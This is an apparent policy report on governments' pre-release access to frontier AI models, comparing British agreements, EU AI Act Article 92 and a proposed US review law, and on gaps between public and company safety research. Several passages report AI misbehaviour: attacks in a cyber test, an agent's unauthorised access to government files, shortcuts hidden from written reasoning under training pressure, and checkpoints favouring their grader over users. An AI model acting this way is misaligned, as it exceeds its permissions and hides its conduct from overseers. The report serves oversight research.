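Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The model has relaxed safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved American members of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest cybersecurity models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement, which said the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". Anthropic did not explain why AISI, a testing body in an allied country, had to wait.

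AISI gave no reason either. In a letter published that month, it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, as The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports. This leaves open whether Anthropic or the American government had decided to keep the model within the United States. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which retells a *Financial Times* report, says some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back, but nobody has confirmed this.

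The suspicion was reasonable after the events of that summer. In June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials learned of a way around the models' safeguards. It lifted the controls on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, as Kumari reported. Also in June, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind to an American company. By August the administration was deciding which organisations could use both companies' restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. CNBC's sources disputed the White House's description of the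 arrangement as voluntary.

At about the same time, however, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office pointed to this when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1. Access may have differed because OpenAI was about to sell Astra to the public, whereas Mythos 5.1 was a version with fewer safeguards for a small group. If so, AISI lost access to the kind of model a security institute would most want to examine.

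AISI had also published its first account of Mythos 5's attacks on real targets only weeks earlier. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, and the two organisations' later joint investigation of the attacks counts against the idea. But when a developer can withhold a model without giving a reason, outsiders cannot rule out an unflattering reason.

### The White House request

On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American testers had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Each company declined to comment to at least one of the two outlets. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to the 22 September releases of Anthropic's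 Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The administration wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. A senior official told *Politico* that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the companies are American, but Bloomberg, in a report carried by Business Standard, called the request a change of policy. The official's account is consistent with AISI's early test of Astra only if American testers had finished with the model first, and neither government has said that they had.

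The security argument has some force, because a model that can find new ways into a computer network is most dangerous before anyone has repaired the weaknesses it finds, and a government will want to repair its own first. But this justifies delaying access, not refusing it. It also does little to explain why a British government laboratory with links to the security services should wait longer than private American companies in Project Glasswing.

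Even a short delay matters. Testing a model before release is valuable because the developer can still change it or decide not to release it. If AISI receives a model three weeks late, it can warn the British government about what the model can do, but the model will already be in use.

The request is also in tension with an earlier promise. According to AISI, the British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access to them. Another part of the American government still asked companies to keep AISI waiting.

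### What Britain regained

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that ministers had been working with developers and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) mentions talks at the United Nations in New York and at a gathering of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

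The word "retain" implies that Britain had never lost access. But IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" received access to major American models, and Infosecurity Magazine wrote that testing had resumed after an American block. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed a general loss of access. AISI had also paused its riskiest cyber tests after the July incident, so some of the testing that restarted in October may have stopped because of that pause rather than an American block.

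Gemini 4 Argon is also a weak example of restored access, because the reported request named OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google. Narayan did not list the other models.

AISI's later publications are better evidence. Its October study of the July incident covered Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, so by then AISI could use the model it had missed in September and read that model's written reasoning. In early December, AISI published cyber results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested with cyber safeguards disabled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

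AISI therefore had substantial access to models from both companies by the end of the year, but it may not have regained access to unreleased ones. It could have done all its work on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 after those models came out, and the published account of the GPT-6.2 Astra test does not give the test's timing.

The government has not published the terms, so outsiders do not know whether American testers must finish before AISI starts, whether their time is limited, or whether the arrangement covers models that developers offer only to American organisations. This secrecy predates the dispute. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

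Asked about the October arrangement, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

### Why Britain has no power to insist

The government has had several chances to give AISI a legal right of access. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software, which a health regulator can examine when the hospital adopts it. It is less suitable for a model that can attack computer networks, because the damage may happen before a regulator sees how people use the model.

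In October 2026 Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and said the government would consider stronger rules on AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, objected that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

A British law would be of limited help. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there. A developer could also respond to a burdensome law by releasing its models later in Britain than elsewhere. The University of Surrey has published a white paper arguing that Britain cannot realistically compete directly with the United States and China in building frontier AI and should look for other ways to keep its freedom of action. The European Union has more leverage because its market is much larger, and its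 law already includes a power to test models.

### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates both AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Article 92 allows the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model in either of two situations:

- The office wants to check whether the developer is obeying the Act, and the documents it has already requested are not enough.
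- The office wants to investigate systemic risks, meaning serious dangers at the scale of the whole EU from the most capable models.

The Act presumes that a model can pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. A panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses such a risk, but the office can act without one.

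Before it starts an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, where each member state has a representative. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards, which could make an evaluation unnecessary. If an evaluation goes ahead, the Commission sends the developer a request for access that states the legal basis, the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The Commission can use its own staff or appoint experts, who must be independent of AI developers and can include members of the scientific panel.

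The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Source code describes how to build and run a model, but a tester could not reproduce what the model does without the weights. Article 92 does not mention weights, activations or versions without safeguards, though "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them. A developer could still argue that deeper access was not appropriate if the Commission could answer its question through an API. The levels of access described at the start therefore also matter legally, because the Commission would need to explain why a question requires a particular level.

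A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20bn, the maximum would be €600m. If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concerns, the Commission can also require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market.

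### The position since August 2026

Developers' duties under the general-purpose rules began on 2 August 2025, but the Act delayed the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market in August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. For AI, the Commission mainly sought to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit decisions. The proposal did not alter the power to evaluate models.

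By December 2026 the Commission had therefore had only four months in which it could fine a developer for refusing access. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, and the Act protects the trade secrets it obtains, so the Commission could begin an evaluation, or drop a planned one after a structured dialogue, without outsiders knowing.

The power is also weaker for unreleased models than its penalties suggest. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The AI Office would therefore have had a weak case for demanding Mythos 5.1 in September, when only American organisations could use it. The Commission's guidelines do apply some duties, such as assessing systemic risk, from the start of a model's main training run and throughout its life. This gives the office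 some basis for asking early questions about a model intended for sale in Europe, but the developer could dispute whether it also gives the office a right to test the model.

A voluntary code of practice partly fills the gap. Developers that signed it in 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to send the AI Office a report on the risks and safeguards of each of their most capable models, normally by the time of release. The office can use the reports to decide which models need closer attention. But reading a developer's account of its own tests is a poor substitute for testing the model, especially if the model may behave differently when it is being tested.

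### Who would do the European tests

The AI Office needs people who can use the access it is entitled to. In 2025 the Commission put the office's staff at more than 125, but that included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and many of the staff work on matters other than frontier models. AISI's technical staff work mainly on frontier models.

In 2025 the Commission sought to buy some of the missing expertise by inviting bids for contracts worth about €9m. The contractors would help it assess risks from general-purpose models, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The sum is about an eighth of what AISI spends in a year, although it comes on top of the office's own budget. The scientific panel, which has up to 60 experts, also advises the office and can take part in evaluations, but it is not a permanent laboratory.

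Hiring contractors is a sensible way to start, since specialist companies already have tests for biological and cyber risks. But many of these companies also work for developers, so the independence rule may exclude some of them. An office that relied on contractors would also find it harder to gain the kind of experience with individual models that AISI has.

### The American AI Security Act

American developers now give CAISI early access under voluntary agreements, and Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review of cyber risks. The American AI Security Act would make a review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 10 November 2026.

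Under the bill, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans, according to MeriTalk. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and others.

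The NSA would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release it.

This last rule protects companies from an agency that is short of staff or slow to decide. But the review could fail when it is most needed, because unusually capable models take longer to test, as AISI found when it raised its computing limits. They are therefore more likely to still be in testing at the deadline. The NSA could prepare by testing the most dangerous abilities first, but Congress would also have to give it enough testers.

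The deadlines would be tight for the NSA. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 just 21 days apart, so if both counted as covered models, the NSA would have had to review them at the same time, along with OpenAI's September releases. For a developer, even 60 days is long, because the wait would use up about a quarter to a half of the lead that AISI estimates closed models have over open-weight ones on cyber tasks, though the developer could continue its research in the meantime.

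Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He has a good point about clearances, since some of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous answer is secret. But the bill's list of dangers is narrow. It omits emotional dependence, and reviewers would consider whether a model underperforms on purpose or acts outside its instructions mainly where this affected cyber or weapons risks.

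The House referred the bill to two committees, and it had not become law by early December.

### Agreement or compulsion

| | British agreements | Article 92 | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | AISI | AI Office or experts it appoints | NSA |
| Timing | Often before release | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Before release and after major changes |
| Grounds | The developer agrees | Insufficient information, or systemic risk | Every covered model |
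| Access | Negotiated; has included full reasoning and versions without safeguards | API, other technical means, source code | The model and information about its training, tests and release |
| Effect on release | The developer decides | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Release generally depends on following recommendations, unless the review is late |

Voluntary access is the quickest route when relations with the developer are good. AISI can begin as soon as a developer sends it a model, without establishing legal grounds or consulting 27 governments. Article 92 is closer to an investigative power, for cases where a developer's own information is unsatisfactory or something has already gone wrong, so it would be unfair to judge it as a slow version of AISI's routine testing. But relying on it means that European officials will usually know less about a new model on the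 day of its release than AISI does when its agreements work.

Agreements have also given AISI deeper access than a legal demand might, including discussions of findings with developers' staff. A company compelled by law could hand over only what the request specifies and explain very little. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that developers respect AISI, and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But a company is unlikely to volunteer the evidence that would embarrass it most, which the Commission could demand.

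A tester that depends on developers' respect has a reason to avoid losing it. AISI has published unwelcome findings, including its announcement of GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on software suppliers on 28 September, days after the reported White House request, but readers cannot see which findings it has chosen not to publish. A legal right of access removes part of this pressure, because the developer cannot punish a critical evaluation by refusing the next one.

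Requiring access by law would not necessarily make results more public. The NSA does much of its work in secret, and the AI Office would have to protect companies' confidential information. But a law could require a public summary with the dangerous details removed, like those AISI already publishes.

No European or British law can fully end dependence on the United States. If the AI Office had demanded access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 during the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic might have had to choose between breaking American law and paying a European fine. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission objected at the time that security was a common concern and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Article 92 would not have given European testers either model, but it would have strengthened the Commission's position in a negotiation, because a company facing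 a large fine has a reason to argue Europe's case in Washington.

For a country without its own frontier developers, the best arrangement is probably to combine agreements for routine testing before release with a legal power to use when an agreement breaks down. Britain has only the agreements. The EU has the legal power, but it has fewer technical staff and less experience than Britain, so developers have less reason to want its testers involved early.

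### Relying on another country's tests

Most governments have neither early access nor the means to use it, and their institutes depend on what others share. In May 2026, for example, Britain's AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute and to work with it on good practice in evaluation. Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety a month later. AISI also coordinates an international network for measuring and evaluating AI, whose ten members include Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

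Interest grew after AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026 and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Sharing results saves these countries from repeating expensive tests. For example, a bank in Sydney can use another country's finding that a model can break into a well-defended network.

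Shared findings are less useful for questions specific to one country. In September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. British tests could have warned Australian officials that agents sometimes do this, but the officials would need the website's records and OpenAI's help to find out what happened. An institute that receives only conclusions also cannot vary a test to see whether the result holds for its own systems or in a language the original testers did not try.

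Open-weight models avoid much of this difficulty because every institute can download the same weights and check another's results. Sharing can also keep research public when one partner stops publishing. In late July 2026, after CAISI had stopped adding new assessments to its web page, AISI published a joint evaluation with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In that evaluation, Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

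On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he also wants the G20 group of large economies to agree during Britain's presidency in 2027 that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. Other countries could benefit quickly, since AISI can teach its methods and give away its software without anyone's permission. But what it may tell them about a particular unreleased model depends on the developer's consent and, after the events of September, possibly on the US government's.

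## How public and company research priorities compare

Public programmes on frontier AI often justify themselves by claiming that developers leave important research undone because it isn't profitable. DARPA makes this claim most directly. Two ways to check it are to count what developers publish and to compare their stated research agendas with the public ones. Both are imperfect, since a company can study a subject for years without telling anyone.

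### What companies published up to 2025

For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

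A language model then sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment (putting a model into use), ethics and bias, the safety of agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. The researchers divided the credit for papers with authors at several institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

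Counted this way, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities 3,578. About 16% of the companies' papers were on safety and reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities'. For safety and reliability papers alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. These figures are evidence against a general claim that companies neglect safety.

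The gaps appear within safety research. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models, mostly in the laboratory before release, while work on ethics and bias came largely from universities. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although filters are among the main protections in products people use. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on chatbot addiction or relationships with chatbots.

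The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where AI might cause harm when used. The last two columns of the table show the resulting counts, adjusted for the number of papers each group published.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
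| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Together, these areas account for about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The paper describes this as severe neglect by companies, but the universities' share is only somewhat higher. The gap is widest in medicine and misinformation. Companies published on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, which makes commercial sense because a customer who gets a false answer may stop paying. Neither group published much on persuasion and similar behaviour, and their rates were almost equal.

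Universities also wrote little about persuasion, which a lack of profit cannot explain. Strauss and colleagues suggest one reason is that outside researchers rarely get the records they would need. Companies can see what people ask their products and how the products respond, but they have reasons not to publish evidence that might hurt sales or help someone sue them.

The keyword counts also include a lot of work that isn't about safety. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers were also in the safety and reliability group. A paper that uses a language model to predict share prices would count under finance, even if it doesn't cover what happens when the model is wrong.

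### What a count of papers misses

The study compares companies with universities, so it can't directly test whether government programmes fill the gaps. It also leaves out system cards, where developers report many of their tests for cyber and biological misuse, so the count understates how much testing the companies did before release.

Unpublished work is a bigger problem. The number of papers can't show whether developers studied emotional dependence closely and kept the results private or hardly studied it. The count fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that the company may have held back papers for competitive reasons. If so, the decline is evidence of secrecy, and the amount of research may even have grown. The practical difference is small for outsiders, who can't check or build on results they haven't seen.

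The citation figures also depend heavily on individual papers. The collection lacks the main record of an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. That paper has about 13,000 citations, more than the study counts for all of MIT's generative AI papers. Including it would have increased the companies' lead, but a measure that one missing paper can change so much is a poor guide to how much work anyone is doing. The study's adjusted totals are also lower in an appendix than in the main text, though the lower totals do not change the comparison much.

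Some of the gaps may have narrowed since March 2025. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 232 posts, a quarter of them by the two teams that study AI's effects on society (30 posts) and the economy (28). Another 50 were on alignment, 39 were by the team that tests models' limits, 35 were on interpretability, and the rest were on engineering and science. The company had combined the societal impacts, economics and testing teams in a new Anthropic Institute in March 2026. The institute's agenda covers jobs, security, AI's interaction with society and AI that speeds up its own development, according to The Insider's *НИИ Anthropic будет изучать влияние ИИ на экономику* (2026).

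A post can be much less substantial than a paper, and one company may not be typical, but the list suggests that developers do publish some work on AI in use. They may be selective about what they publish. An economic index describes how people use a product, whereas a study of users who became dependent on it could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### The agendas side by side

The public priorities come from AISI's 2025 research agenda, CAISI's list of tasks and AI Forge's two sets of challenges. Developers don't publish an exact equivalent, so the last column gives examples from Anthropic's list of research teams, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, and the contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). "Not named" means only that the public agenda doesn't list the topic.

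| Topic | AISI | CAISI | AI Forge | Examples from developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Yes | Mainly attacks on AI systems | Google assesses the risk |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological | Not named | Google assesses all of them |
| Fraud and other crime | Yes | Not named | Not named | Google monitors accounts after launch |
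| Keeping agents under control | Yes | Not named | Yes | Google has a chapter on AI control |
| Model internals | As a tool for other work | Not named | Yes | Anthropic has a team |
| Attacks that corrupt or hijack AI systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI tests for planted instructions |
| Persuasion and emotional dependence | Yes | Not named | Not named | Anthropic studies effects on people |
| Jobs and the economy | Yes | Adoption of foreign systems and competition | Not named | Anthropic has a team |
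| Foreign models | Not a separate topic | Yes | Not named | Anthropic has no team for this |
| Military and classified use | Not named | Not named | Yes | Anthropic has no team for this |

Most rows have entries from both a public programme and a developer, and the last two are the clearest exceptions. CAISI evaluates Chinese models partly because the administration wants to know how the competition is going, and a developer that published similar tests would seem to be disparaging a rival. AI Forge is interested in military use because of who funds it.

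Overlap in a table like this can be misleading, because "keeping agents under control" covers many kinds of work. Control research could include both a company looking for a monitor that catches most accidents without slowing its programmers down and AISI asking whether the same monitor would catch a model trying to avoid it. The table is more useful for finding subjects that nobody claims than for showing that two organisations do the same work.

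The public agendas share several of the gaps found in the publication study. None of the three makes bias or copyright a topic. AISI covers persuasion and has planned studies of whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. CAISI and AI Forge list no similar work, so the two American programmes are least active in the areas where companies seem to publish least. This doesn't support the idea that public money for frontier research goes mainly to what companies neglect, though it may be a sensible division of labour, since courts can deal with copyright and medical regulators with diagnostic software.

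### Research that depends on a developer's access

Some questions, such as those in Anthropic's interpretability research, are open only to people inside a company or outsiders it lets in. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the company's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

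One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain real misbehaviour, including the attacks in AISI's July cyber test. Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text has gone better. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools of this kind, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

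Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* translate a model's activations into words. One copy of Claude describes an activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct it from that description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have kept much of the information. It could still mislead a human reader, for instance if the two copies came to use a word in an unusual way. The method helped researchers find the training data that caused an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to sometimes answer English questions in other languages. Anthropic has released the code, so a public laboratory can try the method on open models, but it could not trace Claude's behaviour to specific training data because it doesn't have that data.

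Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published in December 2025, describes a move from ambitious reverse engineering to practical safety problems where researchers can measure progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested.

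If two of the leading company teams put less effort into fully explaining models, that research becomes a better candidate for public money. NDIF already supports some of it, and AI Forge's first challenge asked for causal accounts of model behaviour. But the companies seem to have moved away from this work partly because it was slow and hard, and a university would face the same difficulty with weaker models and less computing power. The case for public funding is that a university can wait ten years for a result, so it would be a mistake to expect operational tools from a 12-month project.

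A developer can also learn from its own training mistakes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise a model's written reasoning.

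The result matters to public laboratories because they also rely on models' written reasoning. AISI searched thousands of transcripts for plans to underperform. If a developer had trained a model against stating such plans, the search could have found fewer of them even if the model's behaviour had barely changed. An outsider with access only to the finished model might well conclude that it had improved. To find the problem, Google needed to know what the penalty applied to and how the model behaved with and without it. Google published the finding voluntarily, and outsiders don't know how many similar accidents companies have kept to themselves or failed to notice.

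Outsiders can do such research when a developer cooperates. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring results, teaches it to please whoever does the scoring. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then looked at which it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader.

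With access to only the final model, the researchers could have shown that it favoured the grader, but not that this tendency grew during training. AISI had roughly that level of access to Mythos 5.

OpenAI has since widened this kind of access through agreements signed on 16 November with the private organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the terms. Depending on the evaluation, assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the staff responsible. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can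 establish it independently.

The blog welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as an employee. Even so, these four organisations may learn more about the causes of bad behaviour than AISI could in its July investigation. The important distinction in this kind of research is between people to whom a company has given access and everyone else, and government laboratories can be in either group.

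### Knowledge that only states have

Sometimes a company wants to do the research but lacks the knowledge. For example, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic on a classifier that detects questions about building them. The classifier is a model that sorts inputs into worrying and harmless ones.

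Harmless and dangerous questions about nuclear technology are hard to tell apart because they share a vocabulary. A student of nuclear engineering and someone trying to build a bomb may both ask about enriching uranium. A company can block the whole subject, which would frustrate the student, or guess which details matter. The agency's specialists know which details would solve a real problem for a weapon builder, but much of that knowledge is secret, so they can't publish a list. Anthropic has users' conversations that it can't freely pass to a weapons agency. A jointly developed classifier gives the company some of the benefit of the specialists' judgement while each side keeps most of its information private.

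This arrangement limits independent testing. Outside researchers would want to try the classifier on difficult examples, but an agency is least likely to release the most informative ones. They could also learn only a little about ordinary use from a good score on invented questions, because real users are vague, change the subject and ask for things in pieces. The company and the agency could together check how well the classifier handles ordinary use, but others would mostly have to take their word for it.

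This project doesn't fit the neglect claim well, because Anthropic plainly had an interest in the problem. Google also assesses nuclear risks and has outside testers examine its work on weapons. However much these companies spend, they can't determine authoritatively what is dangerous. CAISI may be better able to do so, since NIST has assigned it to develop evaluations with the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies.

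AISI has a similar advantage in criminal misuse, where it develops likely scenarios with the Home Office and the police. But it also planned to analyse the criminal requests people actually make, and doing that properly requires both the state's knowledge of how fraud works and developers' records of what fraudsters type.

### The difference in scale

Developers conduct research on a much larger scale than any public programme. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering, according to *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The company reported that Claude led 26% of its research and development, up from zero in February. Here, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives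 over 25% of its research and development* that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research.

Late in 2026, Anthropic decided to move more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. AISI's entire technical staff in mid-2026 was a little over 100. One company could thus add about as many people to its safety and security work in a single decision as the British government had hired in nearly three years. Many of them, however, will protect the company's own systems, which is not public research.

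Spending on AI itself may matter even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, put the median researcher's use of AI in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to

$2,400 × 250 = $600,000 a year.

CAISI's appropriation of up to $10m for 2026 would pay for about 17 researchers to use AI at $600,000 each, with nothing left for salaries, offices or testing. If each employee costs another $350,000, as the Institute for Progress estimated, the money would cover 10 people. AISI could afford more, but giving 100 technical staff the same amount of AI would cost $60m, or roughly 70% of its annual budget.

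List prices overstate the difference somewhat. OpenAI doesn't pay a retail margin on its own models, and much of its researchers' use goes into building better models, which a public laboratory doesn't need to do. Public researchers can also do valuable work with far less. TrojAI's most interesting results on accidental flaws, for example, came from testers asking why their detectors had failed, which isn't expensive to do.

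Public laboratories should probably choose research that doesn't depend on running the most experiments, since companies are likely to run more. This disadvantage will grow if AI does more of the research, because money can then buy research directly. Developers could reduce it by giving public laboratories credits, as OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to do for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The credits would make the laboratories more capable, but also more dependent on the companies they are supposed to examine.

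### Why the agendas overlap

The simplest explanation for the overlap is that governments and companies worry about the same threats. A model that can break into computer networks concerns both a government responsible for national security and a company that might be blamed for the damage. CAISI's history gives this some support. The Trump administration rewrote the centre's mandate and was hostile to at least one leading developer, but it kept cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as priorities. If those priorities had come mainly from people the previous administration hired, or from companies it listened to, the new one could easily have dropped them.

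The experts AISI hired from the leading company laboratories have probably influenced its methods more than its choice of subjects. Its chief scientist had proposed using debate to supervise AI years before the institute existed, so it is unsurprising that the institute then studied debate. Former company researchers also know which safety problems their old colleagues consider serious, and may give less attention to problems those colleagues never discussed. But AISI also studies crime, emotional dependence and the labour market, so its staff's background has not limited it to a developer's view of safety.

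The evidence of company influence is strongest at AI Forge, where eight developers helped agree on the original challenges. AISI also takes advice from developers. Its researchers on autonomous systems regularly discuss current and future control measures with them, which is hard to avoid if the researchers want to test measures that companies will use. Developers can influence the research even when they give advice in good faith, because they will describe the problems they have noticed, which are the ones they are already working on.

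Companies can't have a very strong influence on AISI's agenda, because it includes subjects that could embarrass them. AISI attacks developers' safeguards and internal monitors, and studies whether chatbots manipulate people. AI Forge's first agenda is weaker evidence of independence, because it left out developers' internal use of their own models.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the research priorities of developers and academics also overlap because both groups learned to worry about the same things. In their view, alignment and evaluation research both grew out of a philosophy concerned with unlikely but catastrophic risks from AI, which spread from a small group of thinkers to the companies and then to universities. This explanation has some merit, since the concern with deceptive models, for example, is older than any model capable of deceiving its testers.

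However, they call these dangers speculative, which is less convincing since the attacks during AISI's July test. Researchers in a tradition can draw attention to a risk before there is much evidence for it and still turn out to be right. Their stronger criticism is that this focus drew attention away from harms that had already reached the courts.

### Where the neglect claim holds

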